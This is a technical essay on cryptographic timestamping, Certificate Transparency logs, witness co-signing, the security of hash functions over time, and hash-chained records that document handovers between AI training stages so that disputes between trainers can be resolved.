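Bitcoin's block times are imprecise. As doc.surf notes, the network accepts times up to two hours in the future, and a block may carry an earlier time than the block before it. B's dispute over the examination is about a difference of days, so a two-hour error would not matter, and publication in a weekly newspaper would give a much less precise date. If two trainers filed within the same hour, a verifier should compare the positions of their blocks, not their stated times.

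The usual alternative to an anchor is a timestamp signed by an authority under the internet standard RFC 3161. IETF's draft *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (September 2026) points out that such a timestamp depends on the authority's private key, continued operation and valid certificates. The draft is a work in progress and expires in March 2027 unless someone updates it.

### Certificate Transparency

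Readers cannot learn anything about a tree's other leaves from its printed root, so B could stamp twenty versions of its text collection in May and later show the hospital whichever suited B best. The operator of a public log publishes every entry, so readers can count B's versions, but only if they can tell which entries are B's.

The largest public logs in use hold website certificates. Companies called certification authorities sign these certificates to vouch that a web address belongs to the holder of a certain key. An authority that is careless or hacked can issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner may never find out. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) therefore designed Certificate Transparency in *RFC 6962*. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, and site owners check the logs for certificates they did not request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *RFC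 9162*, the second version of the design, that the same mechanism could log any binary data, which would include training records.

Such a log is one Merkle tree that grows to the right. From time to time the operator signs the current root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a tree head. Suppose a log has seven entries with hashes h₁ to h₇. Joining them in pairs gives h₁₂, h₃₄ and h₅₆, and then:

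h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

h₅₋₇ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇)

root₇ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₇)

(The standard also puts a different byte in front of leaves and inner nodes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off the contents of an inner node as an entry.)

To show that entry 4 is in the log, the operator supplies h₃, h₁₂ and h₅₋₇, and the reader combines them with the hash of entry 4 to recompute root₇. This is an inclusion proof, and it works like the proof for a single request in a timestamping round.

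A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the reader saved the root when the log had three entries:

root₃ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃)

The operator now supplies h₃, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₇. The reader hashes h₁₂ with h₃ and checks that the result is the saved root₃. Then the reader computes h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, computes h₁₋₄ from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and checks that hashing h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₇ gives root₇. Both roots come from the same h₁₂ and h₃, so the first three entries are unchanged and in their old places unless the operator has found a hash collision.

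Consistency proofs can also show the order in which some records entered the log. If A's record is among the first three entries and B's is not, B's record entered the log after the operator signed root₃. When several entries arrive between two tree heads, the operator still decides their order.

These proofs stay small even in very large logs. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* showed a log with about 1.54 billion entries that was growing by more than 400,000 an hour. An inclusion proof in a log that size needs at most 31 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, and a consistency proof needs at most 32.

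Storing and serving the entries is the expensive part of running a log. Aas (2025) wrote in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that logs of the original design were costing Let's Encrypt, a large certification authority, nearly a million dollars a year. In that design, the operator can answer a submission with a signed promise to add the entry later, usually within 24 hours, and several important logs had missed the deadline. A newer design stores the tree as fixed files of 256 hashes or certificates each, which are easy to copy, and the operator replies only after adding the entry. By June 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* listed only logs of the newer design. The change would matter to a trainer whose case depends on a date, because a signed promise does not prove that the operator added the entry.

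### Equivocation

A consistency proof compares two tree heads that the same reader has seen. A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log. Suppose the operator shows the hospital a version in which A's list of sources includes a publisher's books, and shows the publisher a version that omits them. Because each version only grows, both readers receive valid proofs. This is called equivocation, or a split view. Syta and colleagues point out that someone who steals the operator's signing key can equivocate to selected victims without the operator knowing.

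If the hospital and the publisher compare tree heads, they find two signatures on different roots for the same number of entries, which the operator cannot explain away. It is less certain that anyone will make the comparison. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues wrote that with Merkle trees, readers need not trust logs blindly, because they can detect a split view by comparing roots. RFC 9162, also by Laurie and colleagues, is more cautious. It tells readers to treat each log as a trusted third party and leaves the method of comparing tree heads, known as gossip, to further research.

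*Fortress* (2026) explains that if users can reach each other only through the server they want to check, the server can intercept their messages and hide the discrepancy. Signing the messages does not help when users also get each other's keys from that server. This is a serious problem for a messaging app with millions of strangers, but it should matter much less to three trainers and a hospital, who have contracts with each other and can read out a hash over the telephone.

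*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that a monitor, which inspects every entry in a log, can detect equivocation if readers share tree heads with it. Readers do not need to share the certificates they have seen.

Browsers currently spread the risk over several logs. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed promises from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and the logs must have at least two operators between them. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's own monitor, which checks in near real time that entries appear and that trees remain consistent. These measures make a split view risky for an operator but leave much of the checking to Google.

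### Witnesses who co-sign the log

Syta and colleagues proposed in 2015 to do the comparison in advance. Before readers accept a new tree head, the operator sends it to a group of independent witnesses. Each witness stores the last head it signed, checks that the new one is consistent with it, and then signs the new one. A reader accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it, and can check this without contacting anyone. In a test with network delays of 100 milliseconds, their prototype gathered signatures from 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds and combined them into one compact signature. Adding the method to existing log software took 315 lines of code.

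If a log has N witnesses and readers require M signatures, an operator with two versions of the log needs M signatures on each, so at least 2M − N witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never signs both, because neither version extends the other. If readers require 8 signatures from 15 witnesses, one corrupt witness may be enough to get both versions signed. If they require 11, the operator needs seven corrupt witnesses, but the log stops if five witnesses are offline. Syta and colleagues give the example of a group of more than 3,000 witnesses that can withstand 1,000 colluding members.

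Witnesses do not check the content of the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness cannot tell whether an entry describes legitimate firmware. Witnesses to a training log would likewise sign a tree containing C's account of its fine-tuning whether that account was true or false. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily believe they have verified a log after doing only some of the necessary checks.

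Public witness networks are still small. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and according to the site, the system needs more independent operators. In April 2026, TrustFabric's list of witness servers there contained one for development and one for staging, with a production server still in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its server is fairly likely to encounter bugs. A training log set up that spring with only these servers as witnesses would have relied on test equipment.

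Website certificates may soon create more demand for witnesses. Slides on Transparency.dev outline a 2025 design called Merkle Tree Certificates, in which an authority logs a certificate before issuing it. An inclusion proof and a set of co-signatures replace the ordinary signature on the certificate, and the browser checks both. By June 2026 Google had invited authorities and co-signers to submit their keys for testing, according to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*.

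## What timestamp security rests on and how long it lasts

Every scheme so far relies on the argument that a forger must find a hash collision to insert a new document into an old chain. Cryptographers had long treated this as proven when Buldas and Saarepera tried to write out the proof in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* (2004). They concluded that nobody had published a rigorous proof and that the accepted definition of security was wrong.

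A proof that a timestamping scheme is secure needs an exact definition of a successful attack. The definition has to include every way of making a document look older than it is, even with the timestamping service's help, and exclude what honest users do.

### Why the 1997 definition failed

Haber and Stornetta had published a definition in 1997. Their attacker sends hashes to an honest service that publishes one root per round. The attacker wins by producing a valid certificate for a hash that was not among the requests. Buldas and Saarepera showed that anyone can do this:

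1. Choose two random values, x and z₀, and compute x₀ = h(x, z₀).
2. Send x₀ to the service and receive the sibling hashes that lead from x₀ to the root.
3. Put z₀ at the front of that list, which now leads from x to the root.

x existed before the service received x₀, so nobody has cheated here. Trainer B does much the same when it stamps the Merkle root of its four files and later presents only d₃. The 1997 definition left out what an attacker can compute before making a request, so no scheme could meet it.

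### The patent thief

Buldas and Saarepera based their own definition on a story about patents. A thief computes some hash values in advance, which need not come from real requests, and a dishonest service publishes them as the roots of its rounds. Later an inventor timestamps a description of an invention and makes it public. The thief replaces the inventor's name and looks for sibling hashes that lead from the altered description to one of the old roots. If the thief finds them, the stolen version has the earlier date.

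In the formal version, the thief first outputs a set of roots R. A new document X then appears, drawn at random from some distribution. The thief sees X and outputs a shape *n*, which is the series of left and right turns on the way to a root, and a list *z* of sibling hashes. The thief wins if

F(H(X); n; z) ∈ R

where F starts from the document's hash and combines it with each sibling hash in turn. The scheme is secure if no thief with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

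X must be hard to guess, or the thief could stamp the likely inventions in advance. Buldas and Saarepera therefore require that two documents drawn independently are almost never the same. They call a hash function chain-resistant if it prevents the thief from finding such a path.

### Checking the shape of the path

Collision resistance does not guarantee chain-resistance, because a thief could in principle back-date documents without ever producing a collision. The thief could do this with a tree whose leaves are all the possible hash values in order. For 3-bit hashes, the tree has eight leaves, from 000 to 111. A thief who knew the tree's root and could look up any path in it could back-date any future document, because the document's hash would already be a leaf.

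For 256-bit hashes the tree has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, so nobody can build it. But Buldas and Saarepera constructed hypothetical hash functions for which the lookups are easy and collisions are still hard to find. Standard proof methods would apply to these functions too, so those methods cannot derive chain-resistance from collision resistance. This does not reveal a flaw in any real hash function. A function that behaves like a random one is chain-resistant, and Buldas and Saarepera consider practical schemes justified if their users accept the assumption that the hash function behaves this way.

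They add a check so that the assumption isn't needed. Before it starts operating, the service publishes a template, which is a limited set of permitted shapes, and verifiers reject any certificate whose shape isn't in the set. The simplest template fixes the depth. If every tree has 20 levels, there are about a million permitted shapes, and a certificate with 21 sibling hashes fails. The giant tree no longer helps the thief, because each hash in it needs a different shape and only a limited number are permitted.

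With this check, collision resistance is enough, because a thief who could still win could be used to find a collision. Suppose the thief publishes the roots, receives a new document and produces an answer. We then return the thief to the point just before it received the document and supply a different one. Because the number of roots and shapes is limited, there is a reasonable chance that both answers use the same root and the same shape. The two paths then start from different hashes and end at the same value, so at some level two different inputs gave the same output, which is a collision. The shapes must match because two leaves of an ordinary tree also lead to the same root, one from the left and one from the right, without any collision.

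Buldas and Saarepera wrote in 2004 that no timestamping scheme then in use included this check, so none was provably secure. Certificate Transparency logs, designed later, come close to including it, because the number of entries in a tree head and an entry's position together determine the shape of the entry's path.

### How strong the guarantee is

The proof turns a successful thief into a collision finder, but an inefficient one. A thief who performs T hash operations can prepare at most T roots and T shapes. If the thief succeeds with probability δ, a pair of runs yields a collision with a probability of about δ²/T². Each pair costs 2T operations, so finding a collision takes roughly

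2T × T²/δ² = 2T³/δ²

operations. Buldas and Saarepera consider a thief who performs 2¹⁶ operations, about six seconds' work at 10,000 a second, and succeeds once in 65,000 attempts. This is a serious attack on a timestamping service, yet the formula gives 2⁸¹ operations. Plain search finds a collision in any 160-bit hash, such as SHA-1's, in about 2⁸⁰, so the proof doesn't rule the attack out.

It does rule this out for SHA-256, where plain search takes 2¹²⁸ operations. But for a thief with T = 2⁴⁰ and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, the formula gives 2²⁰¹, which is too high for SHA-256. Buldas and Saarepera concluded that their proof gives practical guarantees only for hashes longer than 400 bits and called for a more efficient proof. In 2010 Buldas and Margus Niitsoo published a tighter proof that lowers the requirement to about 240 bits for a comparable level of security.

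Even a perfect proof would not stop someone from stamping a document's hash without having the document. Suppose A publishes a salted commitment to its checkpoint, and B stamps that commitment the same day. When A later reveals the checkpoint and salt, B has a valid early timestamp for a file it had not seen at the time. The timestamp shows that the commitment existed, but not who could open it. Buldas and Saarepera considered a stronger condition, under which only someone able to work out the document could stamp it, and showed that ordinary hash functions probably cannot meet it.

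### When a hash function fails

These proofs assume that the hash function remains secure. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that timestamping depends on this more heavily than some other uses do. If somebody breaks the function a bank uses to authenticate transfers, the transfers already made are still valid, whereas breaking a function used for timestamping casts doubt on every timestamp issued before the break.

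SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, shows how gradually a hash function can fail. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described a way to find a collision in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of 2⁸⁰. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could choose two different beginnings and extend them into files with the same hash. NIST wants SHA-1 out of use by the end of 2030.

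All these attacks require someone to construct both files together. Trainer C could use them to prepare two accounts of its fine-tuning with the same SHA-1 hash, stamp that hash, and later show whichever account suited it. B could not use them to add exam questions that it first saw in June to a collection stamped in May. To replace a file that someone else stamped years ago, a forger would need to find a second file that matches the existing hash, which nobody has publicly done for SHA-1. A SHA-1 timestamp from 2000 is therefore still fairly good evidence, but one that an interested party obtained in 2021 is weak.

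Haber and Stornetta noted that a forger also needs colliding files that make sense. Only one in 2ᴺ strings of N bytes is plain ASCII text, and they estimated that only about one in 128ᴺ is acceptable English. A strict file format therefore makes the forger's task harder. This would help protect C's written account but probably not a checkpoint, because a forger could alter the last digits of many weights without visibly changing how the model behaves.

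### Renewing a timestamp

A client can renew a timestamp by stamping it again with a sound method before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta proposed this in 1991, but their proposal stamped only the old certificate. They reasoned that before the old method failed, the only way to get a certificate was to request one honestly, so a new timestamp on the certificate would preserve its original date.

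Writing with Dave Bayer in 1992, they corrected this. The old certificate C contains only the document's old hash, y = H_old(D). Suppose B renews C alone, and a method of finding collisions for H_old later appears. The new timestamp still proves that y existed on the original date, but y might now match two documents, and nothing in the renewed record shows which one B had. As Bayer and colleagues explain, B must restamp the document and certificate together:

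y_new = H_new(D ‖ C)

The new hash covers every byte of D. To check the original date, the hospital recomputes y_new from the texts and the old certificate, checks the new timestamp, and then checks the old one. It can rely on the old timestamp because B renewed it while H_old was still sound. B can renew again whenever a newer function begins to look weak, and each renewal also covers the previous certificates.

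### Deleted checkpoints

None of these papers discusses AI training, but the correction also applies there. To renew a commitment to a checkpoint, a trainer must hash the whole checkpoint with the new function. Hashing only the old hash is not enough, so a trainer who has deleted the checkpoint cannot renew the commitment.

Saving a checkpoint of Open-1B (its weights and optimizer state) after every step would take about 1.3 petabytes of storage, while saving one every thousand steps would take 1.3 terabytes. Trainers therefore have good reason to delete most of the checkpoints they save, and a checking scheme called SciCheck deletes them after each epoch, or pass through the data.

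Deleting a checkpoint already limits what its hash can prove, because Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp as invalid if its owner cannot produce the document. Matching old hashes can still show that two trainers recorded the same checkpoint, but this evidence also becomes doubtful once someone can produce collisions.

Anyone who has the file, its certificate and any salt used can renew the timestamp, so B can do this for A's final checkpoint even if A has deleted its own copy. A trainer whose run is reproducible to the last bit, as Open-1B's is, could also recompute a missing checkpoint and compare it with the old hash. The trainer must have kept the data and settings, and must do this before the old hash function fails.

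### When a signature scheme fails

A broken signature scheme does less damage to a timestamp chain, because links and anchors fix a record's date without relying on signatures. Suppose A signs the hash of its final checkpoint, and later a flaw is found that lets anyone forge A's signature on new statements. If A timestamped the hash and signature together before the break, Bayer and colleagues conclude that the signature still counts, because only A could have made it at that time. If A didn't, the hospital cannot tell the signature from a later forgery.

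A hash failure can also undermine signatures. If someone signs only the hash of a file, the signature is valid for any other file with the same hash.

Some of the protections around a chain depend on signatures. A timestamp that consists only of an authority's signature loses its value if others can forge that signature, unless its owner has already anchored it or renewed it by another method. An attacker who could forge tree heads and witness signatures could also show readers a false version of a public log, but that version would not match roots already printed in a newspaper.

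New signature schemes can fail early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using an AI model found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 concern cryptography in use, but the public evidence does not show whether they break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed which. The government had still not named the standards a day later, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

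The government advice from which Valsorda inferred a weakness in elliptic curves includes an instruction to list the algorithms each system uses for key establishment, signatures and certificates. The examples Valsorda quotes from it include no hash functions. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), also infers that some elliptic curves are weaker than people had thought, but writes that the actual risk is unknown. Both readings suggest a weakness in signatures and key exchange. They give no specific reason to distrust SHA-256, but they cannot rule out a problem with it.

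Official plans for defending against quantum computers also concentrate on public-key methods. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes NIST's programme as a move to new signature and key-establishment schemes. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will disallow the older public-key methods after 2035 and that federal agencies should replace their signatures by 2031. Hash functions are less exposed, because the best known general quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a file matching a given SHA-256 hash.

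A trainer with records signed under an older scheme should timestamp them soon, because a timestamp protects a signature only if it predates the first workable forgery. Outsiders may not know when that was. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would not publish exactly when they made their discoveries.

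## Recording training stages in a hash chain

Trainers A, B and C can use these tools to keep one record of how they built the hospital's model, but they have to write it as they go. A software developer who loses a build log can usually run the build again to get a new one, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a second training run gives different weights. With rare exceptions such as Open-1B, the original record is therefore the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from.

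No published format covers everything such a record needs, but trainers could assemble one from published parts. In the illustrative design here, each trainer publishes a plan before its stage and a stage record after it, and the next trainer signs for the model it receives.

### Plan commitments

Before its first training step, B publishes a plan commitment:

p_B = H(r_A ‖ B ‖ data_B ‖ settings_B)

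Here r_A is A's stage record, and B stands for a hash of B's public key. The other two items are salted commitments, one to B's medical texts and one to its code, settings and random seeds. B anchors p_B to give it a date. Since p_B includes r_A, B cannot have computed p_B before A finished its record.

The settings must include everything another person would need to repeat a step. *AcroMELD* (2026), a project on recovering fillable PDF forms, ties each run to a hash of its scripts, configuration files and list of software versions. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, also list the processor type and driver version, which matter because rounding differs between GPUs.

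Researchers rarely know their final settings before they have tried a few. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) argue that trainers who must commit at the start will either fix settings that may not work or describe them too vaguely to guarantee anything. In their scheme, scientists experiment privately and post a "blueprint" only for runs they want verified. The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, including rejections, so readers can count the official attempts.

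They cannot count the private ones. C could finish a run in secret, post its plan afterwards, and present the result as new a month later. To show that this didn't happen, C's plan can give a rule for the seed instead of a number, such as using the hash of the first Bitcoin block after the plan's anchor. If C follows the rule, the run must be later than the plan.

Plans also change during long runs. If B wants to lower the learning rate halfway through, it can stop at a checkpoint, publish an amended plan that names the checkpoint, and continue from there. It can make the same kind of entry when it restarts after a crash.

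### The stage record

When a stage ends, its trainer publishes a stage record:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ trainer ‖ input checkpoint ‖ data ‖ code, settings and seeds ‖ output checkpoint and optimizer state)

The first item is the previous stage's record, the second identifies the trainer, and the rest are salted commitments. If W is a commitment to a set of weights and O is a commitment to the optimizer state and the trainer's place in the data, the hospital's model has these three records:

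r_A = H(r₀ ‖ A ‖ W₀ ‖ data_A ‖ settings_A ‖ W_A ‖ O_A)

r_B = H(r_A ‖ B ‖ W_A ‖ data_B ‖ settings_B ‖ W_B ‖ O_B)

r_C = H(r_B ‖ C ‖ W_B ‖ data_C ‖ settings_C ‖ W_C ‖ O_C)

A has no earlier record to link to, so it needs some other value for r₀. Last week's newspaper root could be used, and it would also set an earliest date for r_A. W₀ commits to A's initial random weights. In this example, B and C reset the optimizer's averages to zero, and their settings record this. If B had continued with A's averages, its record would list O_A next to W_A.

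Each trainer publishes the seven items (224 bytes in total) with the record, so anyone can recompute the hash. Because data_B and settings_B also appear in B's plan, a reader can recompute p_B from them and confirm that B filed this plan before the run. B signs r_B and anchors it.

The data commitment is a Merkle root, and its value as evidence depends on what the trainer puts in the leaves. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), each leaf is a hash of a sample's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing a single label changes the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes the root in its training ledger from document IDs. If an ID is only a name, someone could rewrite the document without changing the root.

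An ordinary Merkle tree can show that a document is in a collection, but A may need to show that a publisher's book is absent. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe a tree that can prove either. The trainer uses a secret key to compute a place in the tree for each document and stores a salted hash there. It can later prove which place belongs to the book and show that the place is empty. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. A copy of the book with one changed character would have a different place, so the proof covers only exact copies. Meiklejohn and colleagues add that these proofs mean little unless the trainer committed to the data it really used.

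### The handover from A to B

Once A has published r_A, the handover takes four steps:

1. A sends B the weights and the salt for W_A.
2. B hashes the weights with the salt and compares the result with W_A in A's published record. If the two differ, B refuses the file.
3. B signs a receipt containing r_A and W_A and sends it to A, who timestamps it.
4. B publishes its plan, trains, and enters W_A as the input checkpoint in r_B.

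*Poisoned Acoustics* applies the same caution to datasets by having the training program check the Merkle root before it loads any data and stop if the root is wrong. B also has reason to be careful with A's file because some formats can run hidden code when loaded. A correct hash does not protect B if A put the code there. Tan and colleagues recommend refusing such formats.

The receipt makes it hard for B to claim later that A delivered something else. If B takes the file and withholds the receipt, B still acknowledges the delivery when it files r_B, because that record contains W_A.

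B has to copy A's commitment exactly. If B made a new commitment to the same weights with its own salt, the value would differ from W_A, and outsiders could not tell that the two refer to the same model.

The hospital can then run a continuity check to test whether each stage starts from the exact checkpoint where the previous one ended. It compares A's output commitment with B's input commitment, and B's output with C's input. These are 32-byte values, so the hospital doesn't need A's or B's weights. For the released model, C supplies the salt for W_C, and the hospital hashes the files it received. Checking that r_B contains r_A is not enough, because B could link to A's record and still enter a different model as its input. Even when the commitments match, they show only which checkpoint B says it started from.

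The same check applies within a stage if the trainer has recorded it in segments. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol omits this check. It records the weights at the start and end of each segment but does not require one segment's end to match the next one's start, so a trainer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. They note that comparing the committed hashes would fix this. The hash tree that Berghoff (2020) proposes in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* avoids the problem because each checkpoint appears in the tree once, as both the end of one group of steps and the start of the next.

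Honest trainers can fail the continuity check if they convert a model between stages. Saving the weights in another file format may change the hash. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, certainly changes it. The pipeline in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) treats format conversion as a separate stage with its own manifest. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed statement for quantization that contains the hashes of both versions and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. In the chain for the hospital's model, a conversion would have its own record between two training stages. A verifier with the original weights can usually repeat a conversion with little compute.

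### Hashing large checkpoints

Two trainers with identical weights can compute different hashes if they write the weights to disk in different orders. They need a fixed serialisation, a set of rules that turns a checkpoint into exactly one sequence of bytes. Meiklejohn and colleagues' software hashes the files in a model's directory in alphabetical order by full path. Xu and colleagues write the weights as text in a fixed order and round them to eight decimal places to avoid differences caused by floating-point arithmetic.

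Rounding is a poor choice for a large model, and a handover doesn't need it. Two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and among billions of weights some probably will, so the hashes would still differ. The optimizer's average of squared gradients can also be so small that rounding to eight decimal places turns it into zero.

Trainers usually split a large checkpoint into many files, called shards. Each machine can hash its own part, and one machine combines the results. Meiklejohn and colleagues cut large files into one-gigabyte chunks and compute H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)). Sharif instead uses a Merkle tree with one leaf for each tensor, a block of weights such as the matrix for one layer. This works better for handovers because the tensors stay the same even if B stores the model in a different number of files than A. Each leaf should also include the tensor's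 name, shape and number format, since the same bytes can represent different tensors.

Using very small leaves wastes space. Berghoff considered a network of 2²⁷ weights and hashed them 16 at a time. The resulting 2²³ hashes take up 256 megabytes, half as much as the weights. With leaves of one gigabyte, a 140-gigabyte model needs only 140 hashes, or about 4.5 kilobytes.

If the hospital's model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, it takes up 140 gigabytes. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a file of one terabyte in 800 seconds, or 1.25 gigabytes a second. At that speed:

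140 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 112 s

Most of this time is spent reading from disk. They hashed a 48-gigabyte model that fitted in the machine's memory in 1.7 seconds, and at that speed the hospital's model would take about five seconds. If the optimizer keeps two four-byte averages per weight, as in Open-1B, those averages add 560 gigabytes. Hashing the full 700 gigabytes from disk would take a little over nine minutes, which is negligible compared with a training stage that may have lasted weeks.

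It would not be trivial after every step. If the run had as many steps as Open-1B's, 80,957, the hashing would take about 525 days on that machine, or five days if a hundred such machines shared the work equally. Trainers can avoid most of this by logging small items at every step and hashing the weights only now and then. Xu and colleagues allow for an entry after each step or only at chosen checkpoints. An entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, test results and a commitment to the weights. They chain the entries together, starting from the commitment to the initial weights, C₀:

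h₀ = C₀, hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

B can include the last value of this inner chain in its stage record, which commits B to the whole log. Xu and colleagues state that their ledger shows the integrity of the records but does not prove that the training was correct.

Nguyen and colleagues divide a run into segments of 50 steps and publish one Merkle root for each epoch, covering the weights, optimizer state and batch order for every segment. The trainer keeps the segments that a verifier picks for checking and deletes the others. For a small network with about 300,000 weights, this cut storage from 2,312 megabytes to 140. Their largest models had about 500,000 weights, and they did not implement the ledger entries. An epoch is also a poor unit for pretraining a language model, which may pass through its data only about once, so it would be better to file an entry after a fixed number of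 steps.

More frequent checkpoints give a verifier shorter stretches of training to repeat, but they need more storage. Fifty full checkpoints of the hospital's model would take up 35 terabytes. The chain itself adds only a few kilobytes for each signed stage record.

### What existing formats record

Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, published the 2020 design as a proposal, but developers can already sign finished models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for this, built on Sigstore's free software-signing service. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues turned the tool's signature format into a specification in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

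C2PA is an industry group whose standard records the origin of photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply that standard to models. The core standard was at version 2.3 in January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

The two 2026 proposals are less mature. Tan and colleagues wrote a position paper and have not yet evaluated their design. Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless Sharif updated it.

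| Format | Who signs | What the signature covers | Links between stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berghoff, proposal | The trainer | A hash tree of the set-up, training method, data hashes, batch order and checkpoints | Within one run only |
| Sigstore, in use | The model's publisher | Hashes of the model's files | None |
| C2PA, guidance | The model's provider | The model's files, plus any base model, earlier checkpoint or dataset listed as an "ingredient" | Yes, if the provider lists them |
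| Tan and colleagues, position paper | The issuer of each claim | Data, code, software, settings, hardware and the output's hash | A check before each new stage, but no hash of earlier claims |
| Sharif, draft | The provider | Data, weights, quantized versions, deployment and the model's answers | Each statement contains the hash of the one before |

Sigstore lets publishers sign models without looking after a long-term key. A publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google and receives a certificate for a new key, typically valid for ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash, and a public log records the signature. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about half a second for signing, excluding hashing. Convenience matters because fewer than 2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing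 site, used an older signing option that required publishers to manage their own keys.

By default, Sigstore uses ECDSA P-256 signatures, as does Sharif's draft. ECDSA P-256 is a 256-bit elliptic-curve scheme of the kind Valsorda suspects is weak. Sharif plans to add ML-DSA in a later revision. Maruseac and colleagues let publishers supply their own keys and certificates.

Meiklejohn and colleagues say that users cannot learn from a signature alone how the publisher produced a model. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and hardware among planned additions to their format. Sharif's draft covers the data and the weights but has no field for the code, settings or seeds, so a verifier could not repeat a training step from it. C2PA says that providers can add details of the training process but gives few instructions. One of its examples also names SHA-1 for hashing a model file,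 a choice trainers should not copy.

C2PA's guidance comes closest to linking the work of separate trainers. A fine-tuned model's ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data, and each intermediate checkpoint should list the previous checkpoint and the data used since. Under these rules, C's model would point to B's, and B's would point to A's. But C2PA also accepts a credential for the final model alone when nobody intends to release the intermediate checkpoints, so the chain may have gaps.

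Sharif's draft links each statement to the one before, but the chain is designed for a single provider. All the keys derive from that provider's root key, and the draft warns that someone who stole it could forge the entire chain. The draft mentions fine-tuning as a step in a model's life but defines no statement for it, so B and C would have nothing to sign.

None of the five formats includes a countersignature from the receiving trainer. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines the signed claims before a model enters training or deployment, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. B could use such a gate to decide whether to accept A's model. B would then have a log of the decision, but A would have no receipt. Their list of training claims also has no separate entry for the input checkpoint, so B would need to add one to check continuity.

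The formats also don't commit the provider to a training plan before training starts. Sharif's statement about the weights contains the hash of the statement about the data, so the data statement must exist first, but a provider could write both after training has finished.

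## What the chain proves between trainers who distrust one another

Suppose A, B and C adopt the whole design, including plans and receipts, and anchor every entry in a public log that outside witnesses co-sign. A year later the three quarrel, and the hospital has to decide whom to believe.

### What the trainers cannot take back

Suppose C says that the model it received from B contains a backdoor. B can't credibly claim that it delivered a clean model and that C added the backdoor, because B anchored r_B months ago, r_B contains W_B, and C has the file and salt that match W_B. To substitute a clean checkpoint, B would need a second file with the same hash. C can't add a backdoor and blame B either, because the altered file would no longer match W_B. This assumes that C kept its copy and that the hash function was sound when B filed.

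A signed r_A and B signed a receipt for the same checkpoint, so A cannot deny the handover, and neither can later claim that a different file changed hands. This holds only if somebody had tied each public key to a company and nobody else could sign with that company's private key at the time. A can still claim that a thief used its key, but the trainers can limit that excuse by agreeing in their contract that a signature counts unless the key's owner had already reported it stolen.

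Nobody can insert a stage between two anchored ones. Suppose a fourth firm, D, later wants credit for safety training between A's stage and B's. D can write a record that contains r_A, but r_B would also have to contain D's record, and the anchored r_B contains r_A instead. D can file its record as a second successor to r_A, since several firms may build on one model, but the hospital's model does not descend from that branch. The hospital must check r_B against the anchor, because a trainer could supply an altered copy.

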